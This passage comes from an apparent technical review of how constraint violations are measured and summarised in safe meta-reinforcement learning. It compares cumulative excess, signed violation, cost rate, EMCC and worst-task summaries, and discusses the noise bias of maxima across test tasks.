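Xu and Zhu use both kinds of axis, and they label the vertical axis maximum accumulated cost in all of their plots. But in the meta-training plots, this is the cost of a policy that has already taken one adaptation step, so only the meta-test plots can support the claim that the starting policy is safe.

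Cho and Sun describe their meta-test as deploying the trained policy with few-shot adaptation and then evaluating it. If the meta-test follows the same procedure as meta-training, with five updates and a batch of episodes before each one, the agent uses six policies on each test task and the plot shows the cost of the last. Cho and Sun don't state whether the plotted cost also includes the episodes before the updates. *Meta CPO*, the guide to their code, explains how to generate the test environments but not which episodes the plotted cost includes.

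The omission matters most for one of their main results. In a task where a simulated car drives in a circle among hazards, they trained the agent with a cost limit of 10 and tested it with a limit of 5. The adapted policy met the new limit, but an agent that has learned to use its full allowance of 10 would start the test at twice the limit and keep violating it until the updates took effect. The first few batches of episodes would show how long that took.

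It is less clear which episodes Li and colleagues report. They write that adaptation is complete once the agent has enough context (the record of its interaction with the task), and that it can then draw a new estimate of the task for deployment or evaluation, so the reported episodes could come after the ones used to gather context. But their theory treats each episode as a new task to which the agent has to adapt as it acts, and an evaluation set up that way would include all of the adaptation.

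Their method applies a learned safety filter at every time step, including those that gather context. The filter checks the proposed action and replaces it if the estimated probability of staying safe is too low, which is a reason to expect few violations early on. But the filter relies on the agent's current estimate of the task, which is least certain in the first few time steps. Plotting unsafe time steps against time since entering the task would test the filter when it is most likely to fail.

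### The policy before the first update

Some methods are claimed to produce a safer starting policy. This claim is about step 0, because only the step-0 policy comes from meta-training without any data from the new task. Every later policy also depends on the update rule, so low constraint violation at step 5 may mean that the update corrected an unsafe starting policy.

*Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues, 2024) introduced C-MAML, an early method of this type that adds constraints to MAML. The inner loop adapts to each task with a constrained algorithm, and the outer loop requires the adapted policies to stay within the cost limit on average over tasks. To save computation, C-MAML uses a first-order version of MAML, which ignores how a change in the starting policy affects later updates. The outer loop therefore receives little information about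 whether the starting policy itself is safe.

They therefore added another constraint, on the expected cost of the policy before adaptation. A separate network, the safety critic, predicts this cost, and a multiplier η sets its weight in training. This constraint is on an average over tasks, unlike Xu and Zhu's later constraint on the starting policy, so a task well below the limit can offset one above it.

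Daaboul and colleagues tested C-MAML with a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among ten hazards and ten other obstacles. The 106 tasks differed in where these objects were placed, and the cost limit was 5. The robot broke the limit more often during adaptation with η switched off, but sometimes broke it with η on. In the main comparison, they adapted four starting policies with the same constrained algorithm and plotted the average cost at iterations 0 to 10. C-MAML stayed close to the limit. Ordinary MAML and a policy pretrained without meta-learning learned faster than a random policy, but had a higher cost than C-MAML.

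That plot includes step 0, so it tests whether the start is safer, as promised. Averages over 106 tasks can still hide differences between tasks, and the appendix gives the figures for two tasks selected at random. The appendix labels the episodes as exploration, so they are probably the ones the agent learned from.

| Task | Starting policy | Cost at iteration 0 | Highest cost | Measurements above 5, out of 11 | Cost at iteration 10 | Reward at iteration 10 |
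|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | C-MAML | 2.86 | 5.98 | 5 | 4.34 | 2.70 |
| 122 | Pretrained | 7.32 | 14.71 | 5 | 8.25 | 2.39 |
| 122 | Random | 5.70 | 22.99 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 233 | C-MAML | 9.93 | 31.17 | 10 | 0.00 | 2.10 |
| 233 | Pretrained | 45.58 | 59.98 | 11 | 37.11 | 0.06 |
| 233 | Random | 1.76 | 12.21 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

On task 233, C-MAML exceeded the cost limit at every measurement but the last. The robot started at almost twice the limit and reached six times the limit at iteration 3. Reporting only the final policy would hide these violations and make the run look like a complete success, because it ends with a cost of 0 and the highest reward of the three. On task 122, the robot started within the limit and exceeded it only after several updates, by less than 1 each time. These are just two tasks, and the cost on task 233 varies so much that each figure may be based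 on few episodes. But they show that the step-0 policy and the final policy can both be within the limit while policies between them are not.

The averages follow a similar pattern in an easier version of the environment, which has one obstacle besides the hazards and a cost limit of 0.75. C-MAML's mean cost fell during adaptation and reached the limit after ten steps, so it was above the limit for much of that time.

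Measuring cost only at step 0 can be misleading, as the random policy shows. On task 233, the random policy had the lowest starting cost of the three, but its starting reward was −0.18, so it was safe largely because it made no progress on the task. In the easier environment, its cost rose sharply once it began to explore.

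## Adding up cost over the adaptation period

A run such as C-MAML's on task 233 produces a cost at each adaptation step. To compare runs, researchers usually reduce each run's costs to one number. They have to decide whether to compare each cost with the limit before summing, and whether to divide the sum by anything.

### Six measures

C_k is the cost of an episode at adaptation step k, T_k is the episode's length in time steps, and d is the cost limit. Each sum (Σ) in the table below covers all K + 1 steps of the adaptation period, from step 0 to step K. The last two columns apply the formulas to methods A and B from the invented example, assuming every episode lasts 1,000 time steps.

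| Measure | Formula | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cumulative cost | Σ C_k | 132.5 | 106.25 |
| Signed cumulative violation | Σ (C_k − d) | 7.5 | −18.75 |
| Cumulative excess cost | Σ max(0, C_k − d) | 37.5 | 18.75 |
| Cost rate per time step | Σ C_k / Σ T_k | 0.0265 | 0.0213 |
| Violation rate | Number of episodes with C_k > d, divided by K + 1 | 40% | 25% |
| Mean violation size | Σ max(0, C_k − d), divided by the number of episodes with C_k > d | 18.75 | 15 |

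The first five values are averages over the four tasks. The mean violation size is a single average over the violations from all tasks, because B has no violations on tasks 1 to 3 and the formula would divide by zero there.

Method B has the lower value on all six measures, although its final policy has more than twice the cost of A's. The measures overlap a good deal. The signed violation is the raw cost minus (K + 1)d, so the two rank methods in the same order if the methods have the same limit and number of steps. The cumulative excess is the number of violations times their mean size.

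The choice between raw and excess cost depends on what the limit stands for. If every unit of cost is a collision, the raw total is the better measure, because a collision does damage whether or not the limit allows for it. Excess cost treats everything up to the limit as acceptable, so with a limit of 25, an agent with a cost of 24 in every episode scores zero, the same as an agent with no cost. Excess cost suits a limit with a physical meaning, such as the capacity of a battery. If the limit is set by convention, as 25 is, it makes sense to report both.

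These formulas count one episode per adaptation step. A measure of the harm done during learning should weight each step by the number of episodes the agent runs there. If method A gathers data with ten episodes at each of steps 0 to 3, its cumulative excess is 375 per task. Running 40 episodes at step 0 instead of ten raises the total to 1,200.

### Cancellation

On task 2, method A has costs of 50, 30, 20, 15 and 10. Measured from the limit of 25, these are +25, +5, −5, −10 and −15, which add up to exactly zero. According to the signed sum, the agent kept to its limit on this task, even though its first episode cost twice the limit. The cautious later episodes have offset the dangerous early ones. The cumulative excess is 30, because max(0, C_k − d) replaces the three negative terms with zeros. (B's signed value of −18.75 hides a violation in another way, since its three safe tasks outweigh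 task 4.)

Like a limit on average cost, a signed sum suits an energy bill better than it suits accidents.

The distinction between the two sums comes from theoretical work on agents that learn a single unknown CMDP. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) defined constraint regret, the total violation over all learning episodes, both as a signed sum and as a sum of positive parts. They pointed out that the signed sum allows "error cancellations", so a bound on the sum of positive parts also bounds the signed sum, but the reverse doesn't hold. They bounded the sum of positive parts for two algorithms that plan each episode by linear programming, but only the signed sum for two Lagrangian algorithms, which need less computation and are closer to what practitioners use. They left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible for the Lagrangian algorithms.

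Lagrangian methods are prone to cancellation because of how they set λ, the weight on cost. The classical rule changes λ in proportion to C − d at every update. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that this makes λ a running total of past signed violations. A series of cautious policies therefore lowers λ, which lets later policies take more risk until λ rises again. The cost oscillates around the limit while the signed sum of violations stays small.

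Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved the first bound on the positive parts for a Lagrangian method, but their algorithm needed a lot of computation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, introduced a more efficient algorithm that damps the oscillation with a regularisation term. The 2024 paper also describes the extreme case of cancellation, in which an algorithm alternates between a safe and an unsafe policy and has zero signed regret even though every second episode is unsafe. If a car crashes into a wall in one episode, driving very carefully in the next does not make up for the crash. In simple simulated environments, the growth in total violation slowed during learning with the new algorithm but not with unregularised ones.

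The most recent work, *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026), studies a problem that looks more like adaptation. Before each episode, a supervisor observes the operating conditions, such as a drone's payload or the weather forecast for a building, and picks one of several ready-made controllers. It has to learn which controller suits which conditions while keeping the expected cost within a budget. The algorithm recomputes the weight on cost each round from its current estimates, so unused budget from earlier rounds doesn't carry over. In experiments with a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building, its summed positive violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of baselines whose weights depend on past signed violations.

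Pandit and colleagues also illustrate the difference between the sums with a cost that alternates between ε above the budget and ε below it. The signed sum never exceeds ε, but the sum of the positive parts is εT/2 after T rounds. For ε = 1 and 100 rounds, the signed sum is at most 1, while the sum of the positive parts is 50.

Safe meta-reinforcement learning can adopt this literature's measure more easily than its guarantees. The guarantees are bounds showing that total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode approaches zero as episodes accumulate. They provide little information about an agent that adapts in five steps.

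Even when the positive part is taken at each step, low-cost episodes can still cancel high-cost ones within a step, because these theoretical papers apply it to the expected cost of each policy. The erratic policy from the discussion of definitions has an excess of 17.5 if the experimenter calculates each episode's excess and then averages. If the experimenter averages the costs first, the excess is zero, because the mean cost of 20 does not exceed the limit. The episode-by-episode figure is never lower, and Pandit and colleagues treat it as a different and more pessimistic constraint. Averaging first is consistent with a limit on expected cost, while a limit on individual episodes requires the episode-by-episode calculation. A study that reports excess cost should state which method it used, because the results can differ as much as they do here.

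### The length of the period

Suppose that both methods continue for another 20 steps. A's cost stays at 10 on every task, and B's costs stay as they were.

| Measure | A, 5 steps | A, 25 steps | B, 5 steps | B, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per step | 26.5 | 13.3 | 21.25 | 21.25 |
| Signed cumulative violation | 7.5 | −292.5 | −18.75 | −93.75 |
| Cumulative excess cost | 37.5 | 37.5 | 18.75 | 93.75 |
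| Violation rate | 40% | 8% | 25% | 25% |
| Mean violation size | 18.75 | 18.75 | 15 | 15 |

A's mean cost falls from just above the limit to about half of it, and its violation rate falls from 40% to 8%, even though its first five steps are unchanged. An experimenter can lower any measure that divides by the length of the period just by running the adapted policy for longer. The signed sum is affected even more, because each additional safe step subtracts 15 from it. Only the cumulative excess and the mean violation size stay the same for A, because safe steps don't affect either.

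Cumulative excess still depends on when counting stops. Method B adds 3.75 per task at every step, so its total equals A's after ten steps and exceeds it afterwards. B would therefore look better than A in a five-step study but worse in a 25-step study. Both results would be correct, because B keeps violating the limit on task 4 long after A has stopped violating it on any task.

One way to choose the adaptation period is to match it to the time an agent would spend in a task after deployment, if that time is known. Alternatively, a plot of the cumulative excess against the adaptation step lets a reader take the total at any cutoff. The curve flattens once the agent stops violating the limit.

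### How often and how far over the limit

Because the violation rate doesn't measure the size of each violation, studies often report the mean violation size with it. The mean size alone is a bad guide to safety. Suppose one agent exceeds the limit by 2 in each of 50 episodes out of 100, and another exceeds it by 10 in a single episode. The second agent's mean violation size is five times the first's, but its total excess is only 10, compared with 100 for the first.

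The mean violation size can rise when a method improves. If method A had no violations at step 1, its excess cost would fall by more than a quarter, but its mean violation size would rise from 18.75 to 27.5 because only the larger violations at step 0 would remain.

The 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports both the rate and the size of violations. It tests a new rule for setting λ, called ADRC, which estimates disturbances in the cost during training and corrects for them. For each algorithm, the results tables give the violation rate, the "violation magnitude" and the mean cost over all training episodes, with a limit of 25. On AntCircle, where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 14% of episodes with a magnitude of 6.6. TD3-Lagrangian, which uses a different underlying learning algorithm, exceeded it in 31% of episodes with a magnitude of 1.8.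 Their mean costs were 17 and 15, both under the limit, so a reader who saw only the means would miss these violations.

The paper defines magnitude as the average amount by which violating episodes exceed the cost limit, but some of the published figures don't fit that definition. On RacecarButton, where a simulated car has to press buttons, TRPO with another rule for λ, called PID, exceeded the limit of 25 in 87.0% of episodes, with a magnitude of 32.9 and a mean cost of 56.9. If the violating episodes exceeded the limit by an average of 32.9, the average excess over all episodes would be 0.870 × 32.9, or about 28.7. The mean cost could then be at most 25 + 28.7 = 53.7, which is below the reported 56.9, because episodes within the limit only lower the mean. (Averaging over seeds could raise this maximum, but by less than 0.2.) The three numbers are consistent if 32.9 is the average excess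 over all episodes, including those within the limit.

Which method looks better can depend on whether violation magnitude is averaged over all episodes or only those with violations. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, replacing PID with ADRC in TRPO cut the violation rate from 35.4% to 11.3% but raised the magnitude from 1.78 to 2.44. The mean excess across all episodes fell from 0.63 to 0.28 if the reported magnitude is an average over violating episodes, but rose by 37% if it is an average over all episodes. Reporting the violation rate, the cumulative excess and the number of episodes avoids this ambiguity and lets readers calculate either average.

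### Cost rate over training

Ordinary safe reinforcement learning has the same problem on a larger scale, because an agent that learns a single task from scratch may violate its limit at any point in millions of time steps. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure violations over a whole training run.

The oldest measure in common use is the cost rate from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. The cost rate is the total cost during training divided by the number of time steps. Eckel and colleagues note that its main appeal is that a lower rate corresponds directly to fewer unsafe steps.

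In their 2022 evaluation of methods for safety-critical tasks, Zhang and colleagues used five seeds and reported the cost rate over the whole of training alongside that of the trained agent. One task was to balance a pole on a cart without exceeding a limit on angular velocity. Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate policy when it predicts danger, had a cost rate of 16.6% over training and 0.10% at the end. Feasible Actor Critic, a Lagrangian method whose weight on cost varies with the state, had rates of 2.1% and 0.02%.

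The reverse happened on a task with a speed limit. Recovery RL, a standard Lagrangian method and Safety Layer all had a rate of about 8% over training, but their trained agents had rates of 15%, 27% and 13%, respectively. An average over training therefore doesn't show whether an agent became safer or more dangerous.

The cost rate during adaptation uses the usual formula, which divides the total cost of all data-gathering episodes on a test task by the number of time steps. Dividing by time steps also accounts for episodes that end early. But the rate doesn't take the cost limit into account, and averaging over a long adaptation period can hide high costs in the early steps. With episodes of 1,000 time steps, a limit of 25 corresponds to a rate of 0.025. Method A's rate is above that over five adaptation steps, at 0.0265, but well below it over 25, at 0.0133. A separate rate for each adaptation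 step would keep early costs visible and show whether the agent was getting safer.

### The longest unsafe run

Eckel and colleagues object that the cost rate treats one long violation like many brief ones. They compare two paths around a forbidden zone that have similar total costs. On one path the agent spends eight consecutive steps in the zone, and on the other it never spends more than three in a row. They argue that a long violation is more harmful than several short ones and teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies.

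Their alternative is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), the measure behind their Hopper comparison. It works on rollouts, the batches of episodes that an algorithm collects between updates. For a rollout D,

MCC(D) = the highest value, over the episodes in D, of (longest unbroken run of unsafe steps / episode length).

EMCC is the average of MCC(D) over rollouts. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training, so that later behaviour can't make up for earlier behaviour. Within each third, they average only the highest 10% of values.

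The experiments covered five algorithms with three seeds each. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a small task made for the paper in which the agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle, constrained policy optimisation and an algorithm called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, constrained policy optimisation had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had an EMCC of 0.50. A value of 0.50 means that half of an episode was spent in one unbroken violation, which is a serious failure that could not be seen from the cost rate.

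EMCC doesn't take the cost limit into account, so an agent can score well while consistently violating it. On an easier level of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the last third of training, at 0.18. Yet its final policy went straight through the forbidden zone, with a mean cost of 9 against a limit of 5. Nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 give an EMCC of exactly 0.18. Eckel and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

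The measure also tends to put algorithms with larger rollouts at a disadvantage, because the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode. In these experiments, TRPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation collected at least ten episodes per rollout, while the other three algorithms collected one. Constrained policy optimisation still had the lower score on the hardest level of Circle2D, so the difference in rollout size doesn't undermine that comparison. But the conclusion about Hopper is weaker, because TRPO-Lagrangian's higher score there could be partly an effect of rollout size.

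Averaging over the highest 10% of rollouts doesn't work for adaptation, because with one rollout at each of five steps, the highest 10% is a single rollout. It would be simpler to use the same number of episodes at every step for every method, and report the longest unsafe run at each step as a share of episode length. At step 0, this would distinguish a robot that brushes past several hazards from one that drives into a hazard and stays there.

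### Cumulative violation in CRAX

The closest published relative of cumulative excess cost comes from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs simulated safety tasks on graphics processors. Their cumulative violation is

CumViol = 1 / (d(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(Ĉ(t) − d, 0) dt,

where Ĉ(t) is the agent's evaluated cost per episode after t time steps of training and the integral runs from the start of training, T₀, to the end, T₁. The result is the average overshoot as a fraction of the limit. A value of 0.5 means that, averaged over training, the agent was over its limit by half the limit, and 0 means that no evaluation found it over the limit.

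Tomilin and colleagues trained agents for 500 million time steps with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25, and calculated the measure for four algorithms on the easiest level of eight tasks. P3O, which raises its penalty on cost when the agent violates the limit, had the strongest final performance, with the highest reward of any safe method in 8 of 24 settings across all difficulty levels. But during training, it had the highest cumulative violation on all but one of the tasks where violations occurred.

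On Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. All four algorithms ended training within the limit, but only FOCOPS, which barely learned the task, stayed within it throughout.

A score of zero can also mean that the task was easy. On two of the eight tasks, no algorithm exceeded the limit, but even an agent that ignored cost finished within it.

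With a handful of adaptation steps, the integral becomes a sum:

CumViol = 1 / (d(K + 1)) × Σ max(0, C_k − d).

Over five steps, this measure gives 0.30 for method A and 0.15 for method B. Dividing by d is useful when tasks have different limits, as in the experiments of Kwon and colleagues, but the limit cannot be zero. Dividing by the number of steps reintroduces dilution, so over 25 steps A's value drops to 0.06 while B's stays at 0.15. Studies that use this measure should therefore report the number of steps so that readers can recover the total.

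The method of calculating the area under the curve hardly matters over 500 million time steps, but it becomes important over five adaptation steps. The usual method joins neighbouring points with straight lines, which gives the first and last points half the weight of the others. In safe meta-reinforcement learning, the first point is step 0, which is often the most dangerous. This method lowers A's value from 0.30 to 0.24. A plain sum gives every step the same weight.

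The costs in Ĉ(t) come from evaluation episodes rather than the episodes in which the agent gathers data to learn from. The two kinds of episodes probably give similar totals over a training run with hundreds of evaluations, but the totals can differ widely over five adaptation steps. A sum over the data-gathering episodes is therefore the better measure of harm done while learning.

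## Combining violations across test tasks

Cumulative excess cost summarizes the adaptation period on each task as one number, so a study with 30 test tasks has 30 of these numbers, but it usually reports only one. In the invented comparison, method A has a cumulative excess of 50, 30, 40 and 30 on the four tasks, and method B has 0, 0, 0 and 75. B has the lower average, 18.75 against 37.5, but A has the lower maximum, 50 against 75. Which method looks safer therefore depends on how the researcher combines the tasks.

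### Five summaries

The table below defines five ways to summarise the results on m test tasks. The result for a task can be its cost at one adaptation step, its cumulative excess or any other measure for which higher is worse. The last four columns give the values for methods A and B, first for the cost at step 4 and then for the cumulative excess over steps 0 to 4.

| Summary | Definition | Step 4, A | Step 4, B | Excess, A | Excess, B |
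|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task average | Sum of the results, divided by m | 10 | 21.25 | 37.5 | 18.75 |
| Upper quantile, 75% | Smallest value that at least 75% of tasks do not exceed | 10 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Average over the worst half | Mean of the m/2 highest results | 10 | 30 | 45 | 37.5 |
| Worst task | Highest result | 10 | 40 | 50 | 75 |
| Tasks in violation | Tasks over the limit (or with any excess), as a share of m | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

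At step 4, A does better on every summary. Over the whole adaptation period, B does better on every summary except the worst task.

Two of the summaries, the 75% quantile of excess and the share of tasks in violation, don't reflect how bad the worst results are. Three of B's four tasks have no violation, so if the cost on task 4 were 400, B's quantile would still be 0 and its share of tasks in violation still one in four.

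The right way to summarize violations across tasks depends on who bears the harm. A company that pays for everything its delivery robots break cares about the total, which is the average times the number of robots. But safe robots in other kitchens don't help a family whose own kitchen robot is dangerous, so the average is of little use to them.

### Cancellation between tasks

Khattar and colleagues use a task average, which they call the task-averaged constraint violation:

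(1/T) × Σ (E[C under π̂_t] − d_t).

The sum covers tasks t = 1 to T. C is the discounted total cost of an episode, d_t is the cost limit of task t, and π̂_t is the policy the algorithm returns after M learning steps on that task. If tasks have several costs, each cost has its own average.

Averaging the signed differences between cost and limit lets a task below its limit offset a task above it. Suppose an agent has costs of 8 and 6 on two tasks with limits of 10 and 4. The average cost and the average limit are both 7, so the task-averaged violation is zero, even though the agent exceeds the second limit by 50%. Setting negative differences to zero before averaging gives excesses of 0 and 2, with an average of 1. Dividing each excess by its task's limit gives 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. One of the two tasks is in violation.

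The measure also averages over the tasks the agent has encountered so far, so later tasks dilute early violations. If the agent exceeds the limit by 10 on each of its first five tasks and exactly meets it on the rest, the average violation is 5 after ten tasks and 0.5 after 100.

The theorem about this measure is stronger than the definition suggests. In the simplest case, where the learner finds out the best policy for each task afterwards, the average violation is at most a constant times

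(1/√M) × √(log T / T + D²).

D measures how far apart the best policies for the different tasks are. More learning steps per task and more tasks both tighten the bound, but more tasks can't remove the part that comes from D. Khattar and colleagues derive the bound by limiting the violation on each task to at most a nonnegative quantity, then averaging these quantities. The same bound must therefore hold if every negative violation is set to zero before averaging. Their definition allows cancellation, but their guarantee doesn't depend on it, and they could have stated the result for excess cost.

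Even then, the guarantee would apply only to the average across tasks. In the Frozen Lake experiment, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice and holes with a cost limit of 0.3. An average excess of 0.03 over ten grids could mean that the agent stays within the limit on nine grids and incurs a cost of 0.6, twice the limit, on the tenth.

Khattar and colleagues give the agent the tasks one after another and plot its reward and cost on a test task over a few learning steps, averaged over ten runs. A dashed line marks the thresholds, labeled "averaged thresholds" in the captions. Averaging the thresholds causes no difficulty on Frozen Lake, because every grid has the same one.

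Showing the limit as a single line causes difficulty on Acrobot, a robot arm with two links. The agent incurs a cost when a link swings in a prohibited direction, and each link has its own constraint. In the version with similar tasks, Khattar and colleagues add random noise with a variance of 0.1 to each limit, so the limits vary from task to task. The line could be an average over the two links, the tasks or the runs, but they don't say which. A limit typically differs from its default by about 0.3, so a curve that close to the line could be on the wrong side of its own limit. A large gap between a curve and the line would still be informative. Subtracting each run's limit from its cost before averaging would make the limit zero in every run, so the line would be unnecessary.

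### Dilution in HalfCheetah-Vel

Averaging violations across test tasks can mislead even when safe tasks can't cancel out unsafe ones. Li and colleagues count unsafe time steps, which can't be negative, but a safe task still lowers the average.

In the speed-tracking environment, HalfCheetah-Vel, the 30 test tasks have target speeds drawn uniformly from 0 to 3, and the speed limit is 1.5. Reward and safety therefore conflict in only about half of the tasks. Even an agent that has no information about the speed limit should have few violations on the other half, so averaging violations over all 30 tasks gives about half the average over the tasks where the target exceeds the limit.

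The size of this effect depends on which targets the researchers draw. A random sample of 30 tasks will usually include between 10 and 20 with a target above the limit. An agent with 60 unsafe time steps on each of those tasks and none on the others would average 20 unsafe steps per task if the sample included 10 of them, and 40 if it included 20.

Li and colleagues address the problem by plotting five of the test tasks separately, from low target speeds to high ones, next to the average over all 30. They compare their method with PEARL, a standard meta-reinforcement learning algorithm with no safety mechanism, and PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a constraint on expected cost. On the tasks with low targets, their method performed about as well as PEARL. On the tasks with targets above the limit, it gave up reward and kept violations low. PEARL had severe violations on these tasks, and PEARL-Lagrangian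 had fewer, but still well above zero.

The separate panels are needed to tell whether the new method had learned to distinguish the tasks, because an agent that ran slowly on every task would also have a low average violation. The panels rule out that explanation, since such an agent would lose reward on tasks with targets just below the limit, where it could safely run faster.

Averaging across tasks can hide less about the new method's violations than about PEARL-Lagrangian's. The new method's average of 0.5 unsafe steps over 30 tasks is 15 steps in total, so no single task can have more than 15. PEARL-Lagrangian's average of 5 could mean 10 unsafe steps on each of 15 tasks, or 150 on one task and none on the other 29. The five panels leave out 25 tasks, so they can't show how the violations are distributed. Tasks in this environment differ only in target speed, so a scatter plot of unsafe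 steps against target speed could show all 30.

The paper's other environment has only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, with a speed limit of 6. Reward conflicts with safety in both tasks, and Li and colleagues plot each one separately, so neither task's results are hidden in an average.

### The worst task

Khattar and colleagues average the violation over tasks, whereas Xu and Zhu report the highest cost on any task. Xu and Zhu's choice fits their meta-training problem, which is to maximise the average reward over tasks while satisfying the constraint on every task in the distribution.

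Treating reward and cost differently is reasonable. A poor reward on one task may be an acceptable price for good rewards elsewhere, whereas a constraint is supposed to hold regardless of what happens on other tasks. The maximum also needs little interpretation when all tasks have the same limit. If it is below the limit, then so is the measured cost on every test task. (If limits differ, the researcher has to take the maximum of excess cost instead, or a task with a generous limit could supply the maximum while another task is in violation.)

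Xu and Zhu tested their method in six simulated environments. Three require a robot to move on legs (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and the one-legged Hopper), and three require it to avoid collisions (Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle). They compared their method with Cho and Sun's method, MAML plus a penalty on cost, and Meta-CRPO. They report that theirs had higher rewards than all three and complied strictly with the constraints.

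Their conference slides plot the results for Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle. On Point-Circle, the axis for maximum cost in the meta-test is marked from 5 to 25, so methods could differ widely. On Half-Cheetah, it is marked only from 9.5 to 12.5, so methods that look far apart on the plot may differ by a cost of 1 or 2. The slides omit the number of test tasks and the number of episodes on each, which readers need to judge whether a difference of that size is meaningful.

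The maximum over a test set can also miss the worst task in the distribution. If the agent violates the constraint on 5% of all tasks, a random sample of 30 tasks has about a one in five chance of including none of them. The maximum is then below the limit, as Xu and Zhu's constraint requires, even though the agent violates the constraint on some tasks.

### The case against the maximum

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) raises two objections to judging an agent by its worst task. The first is that this ignores every outcome except one. The second is that some tasks end badly whatever the agent does, as with a patient whom no treatment can save, so the worst result may be the same for a good method and a bad one. In safe meta-reinforcement learning, this happens when no policy can meet the limit on some test task. Every method's worst result then exceeds the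 limit, so it reveals little about any of them.

Measurement noise also biases the maximum upward. An experimenter estimates the cost on each task from a limited number of episodes, so each estimate is a little too high or too low. These errors tend to cancel in an average over tasks, but not in the maximum, because a task is more likely to have the highest estimate if that estimate happened to be too high.

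Suppose an agent has a true expected cost of 20 on each of 30 test tasks, below the limit of 25, and each cost estimate has a standard error of 5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 30 estimates will be about 30 on average. A plot of maximum cost would show a clear violation, even though the agent meets the limit on every task.

The other summaries react to the same noise as follows.

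| Summary of the 30 tasks | True value | Average measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Task average | 20 | 20 |
| Average excess cost | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tasks in violation | 0% | 16% |
| Upper quantile, 90% | 20 | 26 |
| Average over the worst 20% | 20 | 27 |
| Worst task | 20 | 30 |

Only the task average is unbiased. The share of tasks in violation is misleading because about five of the 30 tasks appear to exceed the limit, even though the agent meets it on all 30. The average excess is nearly correct because most of the apparent violations are small.

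The bias of the maximum grows with the number of tasks. With the same standard error, the maximum averages 25 for four tasks, 28 for ten, 30 for 30 and 33 for 100. The bias grows faster if the total number of episodes stays the same, because each task then gets fewer of them. If a standard error of 5 comes from ten episodes per task, a study with 30 tasks uses 300 episodes. With those 300 episodes, the maximum would average about 24 on ten tasks, just under the limit, and about 43 on 100 tasks. Testing on more tasks can therefore make the same agent look much more dangerous.

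Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same effect in fairness research, where analysts measure a classifier's accuracy for many groups of people and summarise the differences. Several common summaries use the group with the highest or lowest accuracy. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people split equally into between five and 150 groups. All six summaries they examined overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups, even when the classifier was equally accurate for all of them.

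They prove the bias for some of the summaries with Jensen's inequality, which also covers the maximum over tasks. It implies that if each estimate is right on average, the expected value of the highest estimate is at least the highest true cost, whatever the distribution of the errors.

Noise tends to push the maximum up, so a maximum well below the limit is good evidence that a method is safe on the tested tasks. This bias matters more when comparing methods. Suppose two methods both have a true cost of 20 on all 30 tasks, but one behaves erratically and has a standard error of 5, while the other has a standard error of 2. Their maxima will average 30 and 24, so the first appears to violate the limit of 25 and the second appears to meet it. The erratic method may well be less safe, since more of its episodes exceed the limit, but a plot of expected cost is not meant to measure that. Maxima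 over different numbers of tasks, such as ten in one paper and 50 in another, are also not comparable.

### Reducing the bias

The simplest remedy is to run more episodes on each task. Running four times as many halves the standard error, which lowers the average maximum in the example from 30 to 25. Running sixteen times as many lowers it to 22.6. For a fixed policy in a simulator, this takes only more computing time. It is harder for an agent that adapts using its history, because each additional measurement of its first episode requires restarting the adaptation.

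Another remedy is to find the worst task with one set of episodes and measure its cost with a fresh set. The errors in the second set are independent of the selection, so in the example the fresh estimate averages 20, the true value. When the tasks' true costs differ, this method slightly underestimates the worst task's cost, because the task selected with the first set is sometimes not the worst.

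Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the spread between groups and subtracting the part that noise explains. For tasks, the calculation is

true variance between tasks ≈ variance of the measured costs − average squared standard error.

With a standard error of 5, the second term is 25. If the 30 measured costs also have a variance of about 25, the remainder is about zero, and there is no reason to think the task with the highest cost is harder than the others. If their variance is 61, the remainder is 36, so the true costs have a standard deviation of about 6 across tasks. The remainder indicates whether a high maximum reflects a hard task or an unlucky estimate, but it doesn't provide a corrected maximum.

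Lum and colleagues show that a plain bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, makes the problem worse because resampling adds a second layer of noise about as large as the first. In their simulations, 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value at most 15% of the time. Subtracting both layers of noise raised this to between 93% and 99.7%. The correction can change a conclusion. On census data, an income classifier's true positive rate appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups under the uncorrected intervals, but the corrected intervals included zero.

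### The average over the worst tasks

Averaging over only the worst fraction α of tasks, as Greenberg and colleagues propose, avoids some of the problems of both the average and the maximum. The result equals the average over all tasks when α is 1 and approaches the worst task's value as α goes to 0, so researchers can choose how much weight to give the hard tasks.

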